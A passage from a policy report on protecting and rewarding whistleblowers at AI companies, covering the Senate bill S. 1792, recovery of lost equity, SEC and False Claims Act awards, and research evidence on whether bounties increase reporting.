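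The bill would not protect reports to a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR. It also would not protect an unpaid academic who tests a model, because it covers only people the employer pays.

### Ninety days to complain

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary had not made a final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and have a jury decide the case, unless she had caused the delay in bad faith.

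S. 1792 borrows its procedure from the law on aviation whistleblowers, which has the same contributing-factor rule and standard of proof as California's law. The aviation law allows only 90 days to file a complaint, and the bill keeps that deadline. If a company fires Karim on 1 March, he would have to file by 30 May. If he files on the last day and hears nothing, he could sue from 26 November.

Legal 500 describes S. 1792 as giving whistleblowers six years to file a claim, but that period applies only to the lawsuit. The bill also bars a suit more than three years after the employee knew, or should have known, the relevant facts. Whistleblowers must file a complaint before they can sue, and someone who waits a year for a lawyer might already have missed the deadline for it. Dodd-Frank has almost the same time limits for lawsuits but lets whistleblowers go straight to court.

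This could be a serious problem for equity, because a former employee may learn months later that her company held a share sale without her. If the 90 days ran from the sale, she could lose her claim before she knew she had one. Courts sometimes extend such deadlines, but a bill written for AI companies should start the period when the employee learns of the loss.

### Where lost equity would fit

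The bill forbids an employer to "discriminate" in any manner in the terms of someone's employment or "post-employment" because of a protected report. Equity is a large part of pay at AI companies, so canceling it over a report would probably break this rule. The reference to post-employment should also help former employees if the company excludes them from a tender offer over a report.

It is less clear what she would recover. The bill provides for twice the back pay owed, compensatory damages, legal costs and "any other appropriate remedy", without explaining which of these includes equity. Suppose Ruth's company fires her over a protected report and she wins two years later, when all 15,000 of her unvested units would have vested. If they were still worth $120 each, the possible results would be:

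| How the court treats the lost units | What Ruth recovers |
|---|---|
| As back pay, which the bill doubles | $3.6 million |
| As compensatory damages | $1.8 million |
| As property the company must deliver | 15,000 units |
| As too speculative to value | Nothing |

Ruth has a good argument for back pay, because the units were pay she would have earned by staying. The argument is weaker for vested units that the company canceled, since she had earned those before it fired her. A court might instead order the company to restore them.

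If the court awards money, it must decide what Ruth's units were worth. Ruth would cite the $120 that buyers paid in the last share sale. Her company might cite a lower appraisal of its ordinary shares, of the kind private companies commission for tax purposes, and ask for a further discount because she could not have sold freely. If the appraisal was $80 and the discount was 25%, each unit would be worth $60 and her loss would be $900,000. Her expert would answer that the appraisal already included a discount for the difficulty of selling.

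The date used to value the shares can matter even more than the method. If Anthropic had wrongly denied an employee 10,000 shares in April 2026, the employee's loss would have been $259,100 at that month's sale price and $830,000 at the price the public paid in November.

American courts do not require exact figures in such cases. In *Bigelow v. RKO Radio Pictures*, a 1946 antitrust case, the Supreme Court held that a wrongdoer should bear the risk of uncertainty its own wrong created. A company that holds regular share sales would struggle to argue that its shares have no measurable value. A young company that has never held a sale would have a stronger argument, and an employee there could lose most of her claim.

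### Would one sentence be enough?

Sayidali and colleagues accept that a court might already treat an equity clawback as retaliation, but they would add a sentence saying so rather than leave the question to years of litigation. Their proposal is persuasive because the sentence would not burden an honest company, and an employee deciding whether to report could understand it without a lawyer.

But it would settle the easier part of the dispute. A court that agrees that clawing back equity is retaliation still has to decide what the employee should receive. "Clawback" also does not clearly include halted vesting or exclusion from a share sale. Congress could deal with these problems in two sentences:

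> Retaliation includes canceling, reducing or repurchasing equity, stopping or delaying its vesting, and excluding a covered individual from a sale of shares. Relief includes the equity that the covered individual would otherwise hold or, if it cannot be delivered, its value on the date of judgment.

Delivering the shares avoids most arguments about price and treats Ruth like her colleagues, who also gain or lose as the shares rise or fall. It would not fully compensate her if she missed a chance to sell before the price fell, so a court should be able to add damages for that loss.

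Neither version would have stopped OpenAI's exit papers. Sayidali and colleagues use Kokotajlo's case to show why the sentence is needed, but OpenAI threatened his equity because he would not sign, not because he had made a protected report. It made the same threat to people who had reported nothing. The U.S. Senate bill would stop contracts from waiving the right to report to a regulator, but a promise never to criticize the company in public could remain valid. To stop a repeat, Congress would have to ban companies from making vested equity conditional on a departing employee's signature. It could also let the Department of Labor fine companies that try, much as the SEC can under Rule 21F-17.

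### The bill's progress to December 2026

Grassley introduced S. 1792 on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The Senate referred it to a committee that day, and BillTrack50 lists no later action.

In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons tried a faster route, offering nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment added protection for contractors, but S. 1792 already covered them. The House passed its defense bill by 216 votes to 212 in July. The Senate's version did not reach the floor, although senators voted 50 to 46 in favor of taking it up, according to POGO (2026), a group that monitors the federal government. Without a floor debate, the amendment's best chance was that negotiators would add it to the final bill.

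In late September, Grassley asked the Senate to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent. That procedure avoids a long debate, but any one senator can block it (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*). The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November. Wider talks on AI safety had also stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

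In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a larger House package, the Great American AI Act. Sayidali and colleagues say the draft has its own whistleblower protections, though they consider S. 1792 stronger. The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills and put its rules for frontier developers into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), that bill's main requirements are public information about models, risk plans, incident reports and outside review. The draft's whistleblower terms may not become law along with those requirements.

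The package could even reduce their protection. The draft would suspend for three years state laws on how companies build AI models, and Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. General whistleblower statutes such as section 1102.5 would probably survive. But if Congress displaced SB 53's safety duties, California employees could no longer report breaches of them as violations. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has since been reworking the FRONTIER Act to displace only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes.

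As of early December, Congress had enacted none of these proposals. Negotiators were still working on the defense bill, and Lau and colleagues describe a strong push to add limits on chip exports to it. If the final text leaves out the whistleblower amendment, S. 1792 will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but that may not hurt a bill with sponsors from both parties. The sponsors could revise the new version to mention equity explicitly and replace the 90-day deadline.

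## How the SEC and the False Claims Act pay whistleblowers

Whistleblower laws mostly restore what employees lost to retaliation. Two American programs also pay them for the report itself. The SEC pays people whose information leads to a successful case under securities law. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company for cheating the federal government and keep part of the money recovered. Whistleblowers have received almost $10 billion under the Act since 1986, according to the Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics*.

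### From a tip to an SEC award

The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) sets out four conditions under which the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the SEC to pay a whistleblower. She must report voluntarily, before the SEC or certain other authorities ask her about the matter. Her information must be original, meaning it comes from her own knowledge or analysis. It must lead to a successful enforcement action, and that action must produce more than $1 million in monetary sanctions. The SEC then owes her 10% to 30% of what it collects.

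She also has to give the information to the SEC herself. An employee who told only a journalist or METR would normally get nothing, even if the SEC read the story and fined the company. People whose main job is compliance or internal audit generally cannot claim an award unless an exception applies, such as having told a supervisor or senior officer at least 120 days earlier. This rule would probably exclude some of the Compliance staff who review safety concerns at OpenAI.

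A whistleblower can stay anonymous if a lawyer submits the tip for her, but she must tell the SEC who she is before it pays her. The SEC generally has to keep her identity confidential, though her employer may still guess it.

Suppose Karim's company is still private and raises money by telling investors that its new model gives no useful help with cyberattacks. Karim has test results that show that it does, and he reports the false statement through a lawyer. The SEC wins an order for $25 million but collects only $18 million. Karim's award would be between $1.8 million and $5.4 million, because the uncollected $7 million does not count.

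The SEC presumes that a whistleblower should get the full 30% if the maximum award would not exceed $5 million and the whistleblower has done nothing to reduce it. Karim's case is slightly too large for this presumption, so the SEC would consider how important his information was and how much he helped its investigators, and might settle on 20%, or $3.6 million. If it had collected only $16 million, he would presumably have received the full 30%, or $4.8 million.

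The SEC reduced eight awards in fiscal year 2025 because the whistleblower had waited too long to report, and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or benefited financially from it. Both reasons could apply to employees with equity. If Karim kept quiet until he had sold shares in a tender offer at a price inflated by the false statement, he would have delayed his report and profited from the fraud. He might also have committed insider trading.

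Karim's expected loss from reporting, not counting legal costs and future pay, was $595,000. If a lawyer took a third of a $3.6 million award, he would keep $2.4 million before tax. He would need about a one-in-four chance of winning the award to cover that loss.

### Tips, awards and the missing success rate

The SEC's fiscal year ends on 30 September. The 2024 figures below come from Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, and the 2026 figures from Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026), which summarizes the results the SEC announced in November.

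| Fiscal year | Tips | People awarded | Total awarded | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 24,980 | 47 | Over $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | 48 | Over $60 million | $1.25 million |
| 2026 | About 26,000 | 65 | Over $158 million | $2.4 million |

In 2026 the SEC made one award for every 400 tips, but that ratio does not measure a tip's chance of success. Most awards in any year are for tips from earlier years, and many tips describe nothing that could lead to a $1 million sanction. Two people also sent more than 14,000 of the tips in 2024 and about 12,000 in 2025. Tips from everyone else rose from about 11,000 to about 15,000 between those years.

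In 2025 the SEC granted whistleblower awards to 48 people and denied them to 275, a success rate of about 15%. That rate leaves out everyone whose tip led nowhere, because whistleblowers can apply only after the SEC has won a case. It also counts denials to people whose tips had nothing to do with the case. A well-documented report from an insider like Karim surely does better than the average tip, but no official figure shows how much better.

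The average award is misleading too, because a few people receive most of the money. Two whistleblowers shared about $98 million in 2024, more than a third of that year's total. Jessie Wang (2026) found in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* that three people had received nearly 90% of the $88 million awarded by early August 2026, while 14 others had received less than $500,000 each. An employee with $3 million in equity at stake might not recover that much from an award.

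Awards may also become scarcer, because those paid in the next few years will come partly from a smaller pool of cases and sanctions. The SEC filed 348 enforcement actions in fiscal year 2026, down from 784 in 2023. Excluding money that other cases had already covered, the sanctions it obtained fell from about $2.7 billion in 2025 to $860 million in 2026, according to the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*. At most 16 of its 235 stand-alone cases (less than 7%) were against public companies and their subsidiaries.

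### How long an SEC whistleblower waits

After the SEC wins a case, it posts a notice, and the whistleblower must apply for an award within 90 days. SEC staff then recommend an award or a denial, which she can contest before the final decision. The investigation and any lawsuit that come before this can themselves take years.

The SEC's 2025 report gives no average waiting time, but its accounts show that some whistleblowers wait for payment even after winning an award. The SEC awarded only about $60 million that year, while its whistleblower fund paid out $170 million, so at least $105 million went to people who had won their awards in earlier years. One whistleblower won an award on the last day of the fiscal year and received nothing, because the SEC had not collected any money in the case.

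### A sealed suit under the False Claims Act

Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes the government three times its loss (treble damages) plus penalties. A whistleblower, called the relator, can bring a qui tam suit to recover this money on the government's behalf.

Judge Don Willett (2026), in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, describes how such a suit proceeds. The relator files it under seal, so the company doesn't know about it, and gives a copy to the government. The government has 60 days to investigate and decide whether to join, and the court can extend that period. If the government joins, it takes primary responsibility for the case; otherwise, the relator may continue alone.

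Under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower who sues on the government's behalf, called a relator, normally receives 15% to 25% of the recovery if the government joins the case and 25% to 30% if it does not. If she wins, she can also make the company pay her reasonable legal fees.

Suppose an AI company sells a model to a federal agency for $20 million. The contract requires the company to test whether the model helps with cyberattacks, and the company falsely certifies that it ran the test. Ruth, an employee, files a qui tam suit. If the model is worthless to the agency without the test, the loss is $20 million and treble damages are $60 million. The company settles for $40 million. Ruth receives between $6 million and $10 million if the government joined the suit, or between $10 million and $12 million if she pursued it alone.

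The company would argue that the agency had received a useful model and had lost much less. If a court put the loss at $2 million, treble damages would be $6 million, and Ruth would get at most $1.8 million before any share of the penalties. The contract price is therefore a poor guide to what a relator can expect.

Ruth would probably prefer the government to join, even though her percentage would be smaller. From 1987 to 2025, cases that the government joined or otherwise pursued produced 87% of the money from qui tam suits. This is presumably partly because the government chooses stronger cases, but it also has investigators and legal powers that a relator lacks.

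Once the seal ends, the company will normally learn Ruth's name from the complaint, perhaps while she still has unvested equity. The False Claims Act forbids retaliation, but her share of any recovery might not arrive for years, so she would still need the protections in the model clause.

### A record year in which much of the money is unpaid

Whistleblowers filed 1,297 qui tam suits in fiscal year 2025, up from 980 the year before. False Claims Act settlements and judgments exceeded $6.8 billion in fiscal year 2025, with $5.3 billion coming from qui tam suits. The Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* describes both the number of suits and the total recovery as records.

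Relators received $330 million that year, 6% of the $5.3 billion. The percentage is low because the total includes judgments that companies have not yet paid, while relators receive a share only of money the government has collected. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* gives the example of a $1.6 billion verdict, then on appeal, against Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Janssen.

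Earlier years are a better guide, and from 1987 to 2024 relators received 16.6% of recoveries when the government joined their cases and 23.7% when it declined. The second figure is slightly below the 25% statutory minimum for such cases, probably because relators earn a share only of the part of a settlement that their own claims produced.

Most of the money comes from health care, which accounted for more than $5.7 billion of the 2025 total. Only 41 of that year's qui tam suits mainly concerned the Department of Defense, a more likely customer for an AI company's models. Such suits can still recover large sums, and military cases begun by whistleblowers produced $534 million in 2025.

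### How the government can end a whistleblower's suit

Brook Jackson's case shows how much a relator depends on the government. Ventavia hired her in September 2020 to help run trial sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. Within about two weeks, she had repeatedly warned her supervisors about breaches of the trial's rules and recommended that they stop enrolling patients. On the day she contacted the Food and Drug Administration, Ventavia fired her, saying she was not a "good fit".

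Jackson filed a qui tam suit in January 2021. The government declined to join, so she continued alone. It later stepped in to have the suit dismissed, arguing that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden federal agencies. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on 13 November 2026.

The courts did not decide whether the trial data were sound, so the case is not evidence that Jackson was right. But the case suggests a serious risk for an AI employee. If the government wants to keep using a model, it can try to get a suit that questions the model's safety dismissed, even if it earlier chose to let the relator proceed.

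Jackson also lost her federal retaliation claim. The trial court found that she had not adequately alleged that she engaged in protected activity or that Ventavia knew of any, and the appeals court agreed that the claim should fail. The False Claims Act protects efforts to stop fraud on the government, and a safety warning alone may not qualify. An engineer who believes her company is misleading a federal customer should therefore say so explicitly in her internal report.

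### The constitutional challenge in the Zafirov case

Some judges doubt that the Constitution allows qui tam suits, in which private people sue on the government's behalf. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in a 2023 dissent that such suits had long inhabited "something of a constitutional twilight zone". Two other justices agreed that the Supreme Court should consider the question in a suitable case, according to the law firm Seyfarth.

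In 2019 a family doctor, Clarissa Zafirov, filed a qui tam suit accusing her employer and several insurers of exaggerating how ill patients were to collect more federal money. A Florida district judge dismissed it on 30 September 2024. The judge held that relators exercise so much government power that they are federal officers, and that the Constitution requires such officers to be appointed by the president, a department head or a court. The Justice Department defended qui tam suits against similar challenges around the country.

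The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, reversed that ruling on 1 September 2026. According to the National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo*, the court held that relators are not officers because they do not occupy a "continuing position" established by law. Four other federal appeals courts consider qui tam suits constitutional.

The Eleventh Circuit sent two further arguments against qui tam suits back to the district court: that they give private people executive power that belongs to the president, and that they interfere with his duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. The defendants had until 30 November to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case (Holland & Knight, 2026), but no petition had been reported by early December.

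Defendants have raised the same objections elsewhere. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* describes Janssen's appeal in the Third Circuit, which heard the case in March 2026 and then referred it to mediation. For now, an AI employee can still file a qui tam suit. But these suits often last for years, and a Supreme Court ruling against qui tam suits could end hers before she received anything.

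### What an AI employee could claim today

An employee of an AI company has the best chance of an SEC award if they report evidence that the company lied to investors. Securities law prohibits fraud in any sale of shares, including a private funding round. In April 2025 the SEC sued the founder of Nate, a private company with a shopping app, alleging that he had raised more than $42 million by falsely claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. Bracewell's *Fewer Cases, Sharper Focus* notes that disclosures about AI remain an SEC priority.

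The law also protects people who sell shares. If a company lies to employees about its prospects and then buys back their equity in a tender offer, those employees may be victims of fraud.

A false statement about safety has to be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A lie about whether the company's main product had failed a test for dangerous capabilities might well qualify. The resulting sanctions must also exceed $1 million. In March 2024 the SEC settled its first cases against investment advisers that had exaggerated their use of AI, but the two firms paid only $400,000 between them, which was too little for an award.

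The False Claims Act applies only if the company knowingly made a false statement that mattered to a federal payment. The Justice Department already pursues contractors that knowingly violate cybersecurity requirements, and falsely certifying that a required AI safety test was done would be similar. But the company would have a strong defense if the agency knew the test had not been done and paid anyway.

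In such a case, employees may struggle to show both what the company said and that it was false. An engineer who knows what the tests found may not have seen what the company told investors or a federal agency, and the finance and sales staff who know what it promised may not know that the promise was false. A public listing helps, because an Anthropic engineer can compare what she sees at work with the company's public filings.

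The table applies both programs to different versions of Karim's discovery that a model gives effective help with cyberattacks.

| What the company does | Possible SEC award? | Possible False Claims Act share? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells investors that the model passed a test it failed | Yes | Only if the lie also affects a federal payment |
| Falsely certifies to an agency that it ran a required test | Only if it also misleads investors | Yes |
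| Skips a test in its own safety framework but deceives nobody | No | No |
| Describes the danger accurately and releases the model | No | No |

### Why an honestly described danger earns nothing

The last row matters most for AI safety. If Karim's company tells investors and its federal customers exactly what the model can do, it has deceived neither group, however dangerous the release is. Neither program would pay Karim for his report, even if it were accurate, urgent and useful to the government. California can fine a large developer that breaches its duties under SB 53, but the law gives the person who reported the breach no share of the fine.

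This limit is reasonable for programs that Congress designed to catch fraud. When a company discloses a danger, investors can decide whether to buy its shares and agencies can decide whether to use its model. But a cyberattack could harm people who have never dealt with the company, and disclosure to investors does not protect them.

The two programs show that the government can pay private people large sums for evidence of wrongdoing, and can set the payment as a percentage of what it recovers. When the SEC collects $18 million, it does not need to estimate how much harm the whistleblower prevented. This does not establish that the government can put a price on a warning, because someone who rewarded Karim for warning of an attack that never happened would have to estimate how likely the attack was and how much harm it would have done.

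The SEC program can also pay an employee more for waiting to report a danger. Suppose Karim discovers the danger a month before his company describes the model to investors. If he warns his managers at once and they correct the description, there is no fraud and no award. If he says nothing until the company has misled investors and then goes promptly to the SEC, he could receive $3.6 million. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay in reporting a violation, but here there was no violation to report until the company misled investors.

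## What the evidence says about paying whistleblowers

Whistleblowers have received billions of dollars from the SEC and under the False Claims Act, but those totals don't show how many would have stayed silent without the money. Researchers have tried to find out by studying past whistleblowers, comparing industries and courts, and running experiments. Most of their results favor rewards, but nearly all concern fraud rather than dangerous technology.

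### What past whistleblowers wanted

For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (2026), Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of well-known whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. The researchers typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reading interviews and news reports.

At least 87% of the whistleblowers had a moral motive, at least 33% had a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation; this is a range because the sources were inconclusive in some cases.

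The low figure for financial motives means little, because most of these people had no chance of a reward. Only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them, and one of those four could have won only compensation for retaliation. Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of any sanction, perhaps more than the SEC's 10% to 30%, but they base this mainly on other people's research.

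A deeper problem is that everyone in the sample reported. Suppose 100 employees each discover a serious danger, and five of them report it for moral reasons without being offered a reward. A researcher who interviews those five will learn that they had moral motives, but not whether a reward would have persuaded ten of the other 95 to report or put off two of the five. Beri and Baker acknowledge this limit and that their sample favors famous cases. They looked for information on colleagues who had stayed silent, but found too little to publish.

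In *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) studied relators, whistleblowers who stood to gain financially. According to Beri and Baker, the 26 relators' top three motives were integrity, justice and altruism, and half reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. Bankhead (2010) reported that many felt the money did not match their sacrifices.

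People rarely tell an interviewer that they acted for money, so these answers may exaggerate the role of conscience. But even if the answers are honest, they don't show that the money was unnecessary. An engineer who wants to do the right thing but can't afford to lose her job might report only if she expects a reward, and still truthfully name integrity as her motive.

### Health care fraud, where employees could expect a reward

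A better test compares wrongdoing that could earn a whistleblower a reward with wrongdoing that could not. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009) makes this comparison using 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Dyck, Morse and Zingales started from shareholder lawsuits, removed those that courts dismissed or companies settled for less than $3 million, and read about 800 news articles on each remaining case to identify who first exposed the alleged fraud.

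The government pays for much of American health care, so an employee who exposes fraud there is more likely to have a claim under the False Claims Act. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but 14% of those in other industries.

Dyck and colleagues tested three other explanations for this difference. A smaller share of lawsuits in health care than in other industries ended in dismissal or a settlement below $3 million, which suggests that rewards were not simply attracting frivolous claims. The pattern did not appear in other regulated industries, which suggests that it was not simply due to employees in regulated industries being more sensitive to wrongdoing. Companies with fewer layers of management did have more employee whistleblowers, perhaps because more of their staff could see what executives were doing, but the health care effect was about as large after accounting for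 this.

These percentages are based on few cases. The whole sample included only 27 employee whistleblowers, and the published figures imply that employees exposed about seven of roughly 17 health care frauds. If someone else had exposed two of those seven, the employees' share would have been 29% instead of 41%. Health care workers may also have had other reasons to speak up, such as seeing patients suffer.

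The same data offer little evidence that protection works without payment. The share of frauds that employees exposed fell from 18% to 13% after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 introduced its protections. The drop doesn't show that the protections failed, because auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% over the same period, which left a smaller share for everyone else, and the sample ended only two years after the law passed.

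### Three court rulings that raised the reward

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) uses a much larger sample, 5,138 qui tam suits filed between 1994 and 2012. The setting was close to a natural experiment because three federal appeals courts had made suits more rewarding in their own regions. In 1994 one court limited the government's power to block settlements in suits it had not joined. In 2002 another let whistleblowers recover more than the damages they had first claimed, and in 2007 a third allowed penalties much larger than the government's loss.

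The study compared the change in the number of suits in the affected districts with the change elsewhere, so that a nationwide increase would not count as an effect of the rulings. Suits in the affected districts rose by 6.9%. The average district received fewer than three suits a year, so the increase was about one extra suit per district every four or five years.

Dey and colleagues argue that the extra suits were not weak. After the rulings, the Justice Department investigated suits in the affected districts for 36.5% longer on average, and the share it joined and the share that ended in a settlement each rose by about 3%. These changes are some evidence of quality, but the 1994 ruling could have caused part of them even if the suits were no better, because it made settlements easier to reach and gave the government a reason to join suits so that it could police the settlements.

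Higher rewards also did not seem to discourage relators from telling their employers first. The share who had done so did not fall measurably, and the estimate rules out a drop of more than about 1.5 percentage points. This fits the interviews with pharmaceutical relators, nearly all of whom had first tried to fix the problem internally. But the data cover only disputes that became lawsuits, so they omit cases where a company fixed the problem after an internal report.

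All three rulings increased an existing reward. A person who reports an AI danger that breaks no law currently earns nothing, and introducing a reward could have quite a different effect from raising one.

### What relators lost and what they could expect to win

Dey and colleagues also used public records to track up to 1,168 whistleblowers. They compared each with someone of the same gender and a similar age who had held a similar job at the same company. In the ten years after filing, the whistleblowers' annual income was $5,500 to $6,500 lower, or 7.3% to 8.6%.

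The researchers estimated each person's income from the median income in their neighborhood. A whistleblower who took a large pay cut but kept her house would therefore appear to have lost no income, so the true losses could be larger.

Against this loss, a relator could expect a reward estimated at about $140,000. Most relators received far less, because fewer than 30% of the suits ended in a settlement. Those who won waited an average of four years for their money.

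Their findings are less bleak than those of Dyck and colleagues, who found that 82% of named employee whistleblowers said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. Both accounts may be right, since people can suffer retaliation and later recover. Among 89 whistleblowers with profiles on a professional networking site, 52% moved to a job at least as good as the one they left. But people whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep such a profile.

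### Fraud that rewards may have prevented

Counts of reports and lawsuits leave out any wrongdoing that a reward prevents. A manager has more reason to avoid fraud if any of her colleagues could earn millions by exposing it.

Philip Berger and Heemin Lee estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act's whistleblower provision reduced the likelihood of corporate financial fraud by 12% to 22%, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?*. If 15 of every 100 companies would otherwise have committed fraud, a reduction of that size would mean two or three fewer companies doing so. The provision combined bounties with protection against retaliation, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of the bounties.

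Nobody can count undetected fraud directly. According to Chicago Booth, Lee's study of state versions of the False Claims Act instead used models that flag warning signs such as inflated sales and overstated inventory. A company could reduce those signs by hiding its fraud better. Lee also found that auditors charged about 5% less once a company was exposed to such a law, which suggests they saw less risk, but Berger and Lee found no significant change in audit fees after Dodd-Frank.

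Whistleblower.law's *New Economic Study*, a law firm's summary of research by Jetson Leder-Luis, reports that health care whistleblowers saved the government ten times what it collected in settlements. Leder-Luis examined four groups of suits over similar kinds of fraud, using claims data from Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for older people. These groups may not represent qui tam suits in general. The result also doesn't show whether the whistleblowers would have come forward without a share of the money.

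### Whether money displaces conscience

Critics worry that rewards cause motivation crowding-out, in which payment weakens people's existing reasons for doing something. A paid whistleblower may feel less principled, or fear that others will think she did it for the money.

In theory, a small reward can be worse than none if being paid weakens a person's desire to do the right thing. Suppose Ruth would give up as much as $50,000 to report because it is right, but only $20,000 if someone were paying her to do it. With a $10,000 reward, she would accept a cost of up to $30,000, which is less than she would accept with no reward. With a $100,000 reward, she would accept up to $120,000.

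*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017 draft of a paper published in 2020) tested whistleblower rewards on 324 participants at a Californian university. Some played the managers and employees of small firms, and the rest played the public. A manager could break the law to increase the firm's earnings, including the employees' share, but six members of the public would each lose $1.

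Employees decided in advance whether they would report a manager who broke the law. Reporting cost them $2.50 and cost a guilty manager $7. In half of the conditions, reporting also earned a $5 reward, for a net gain of $2.50. The researchers also varied whether the public knew that the manager's lawbreaking cost it money, and whether members of the public could send the reporter a smiling or frowning face.

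| Condition | Would report without a reward | Would report with a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of its loss, no messages | 21% | 61% |
| Public unaware of its loss, messages allowed | 6% | 31% |
| Public aware of its loss, no messages | 25% | 19% |
| Public aware of its loss, messages allowed | 22% | 55% |

Across all conditions, 45% of employees would report with a reward and 19% without one. The reward failed to increase reporting only when the public knew about its loss but could not judge the reporter. Butler and colleagues suggest that money may have displaced conscience in that case. But only 16 employees were offered a reward in that case and 16 were not. Three would report with the reward and four without it, a difference of one person. In a later version of the paper, they conclude that rewards do not substantially crowd out motives that depend on social judgment.

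Other experiments they review had mostly similar results. Schmolke and Utikal found that even fairly small rewards made people much more likely to report, and Breuer found the same for tax evasion, with little sign of crowding-out.

A field experiment at the Afghan Ministry of Education provides stronger evidence that paying for reports can do harm. Fiorin's *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing* describes how employees reported confidentially on whether their colleagues had come to work. Among employees who had been shown examples of the penalties absentees might face, 15% reported a colleague when reports were unpaid, compared with 10% when they were paid. Fiorin attributes the fall to a moral aversion to being paid for harming others. That aversion may be weaker when the person harmed is a manager who has taken money from strangers, as in the Californian experiment.

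In *The Incentives Matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) described misconduct to people and asked how they would respond. They concluded that rewards could be unnecessary, or even counterproductive, when people already found the misconduct morally outrageous. But participants only said what they would do, and it is easier to say one would report serious misconduct without a reward than to do it.

Beri and Baker also cite Niklas Wallmeier's *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection* (2023) as a literature review showing that rewards increase reporting but that the evidence on crowding-out conflicts. The paper describes a laboratory experiment that varied whistleblowers' immunity and anonymity, not their pay, so it is not evidence about bounties. Its results suggest that protection could deter wrongdoing but could also damage cooperation between managers and employees, which is a reason to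 design protection carefully.

### From financial fraud to AI danger

Karim has to report what a model might let criminals do, and none of these studies tested whether a reward makes people more willing to report a danger that may never cause harm. In the Californian experiment, employees decided what to do if their manager had definitely broken the law. In the Afghan study, officials either came to work or did not. Fraud cases usually end in a judgment, a settlement or a dismissal.

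Uncertainty also makes a reward less attractive. If Karim thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that officials will accept his forecast, a $1 million reward is worth $100,000 to him on average. Uncertainty also weakens the reassuring findings about frivolous claims. Those studies used dismissals and settlements to separate strong cases from weak ones, a test that wouldn't be available to an agency that pays for warnings about lawful dangers.

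The evidence applies better to cases where a company lies about a safety test. An employee can document the lie much as a relator documents a false invoice, and a manager who expects this has more reason to tell the truth.

The size of the awards is another problem. An average relator could expect $140,000, which would cover less than a quarter of Karim's expected loss of $595,000. A $1 million award would multiply the wealth of someone with $200,000 by six, but would add only 5% to the wealth of someone with $20 million. Wealth can also make reporting easier, because a rich employee can afford to lose her salary, but it helps much less if most of it is equity she cannot sell.

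Fiorin's result may matter more at an AI company than in most workplaces. An employee who would report a risk to protect the public, even if her colleagues' shares lost value, might be much more reluctant to do so for a bounty. Coxon's warning was also more credible because he had given up equity to make it, and a company could more easily dismiss a critic who stood to earn millions.

Bounties therefore seem more likely to influence contractors and outside testers, whose finances are probably closer to those of the relators in these studies. A reliable promise of continued vesting would reduce Karim's expected loss by $375,000, more than twice what the average relator could expect to win.

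## Designing a bounty for AI hazards

The designer of a bounty for AI hazards has to decide what to pay for, who judges the reports, where the money comes from, how much to pay and when. The main proposals for AI base most of these choices on the SEC's whistleblower program, which is better suited to reports of lies to investors than to reports of dangerous models. Two American programs that deal with physical harm, one for unsafe vehicles and one for pollution from ships, are closer precedents.

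### What to pay for

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, can pay an employee or contractor of a car company who reports a defect likely to cause an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury. The report can qualify even if no one has broken a law. But NHTSA pays only if the information leads to an enforcement action with penalties above $1 million, so in practice it rewards proof of a violation.

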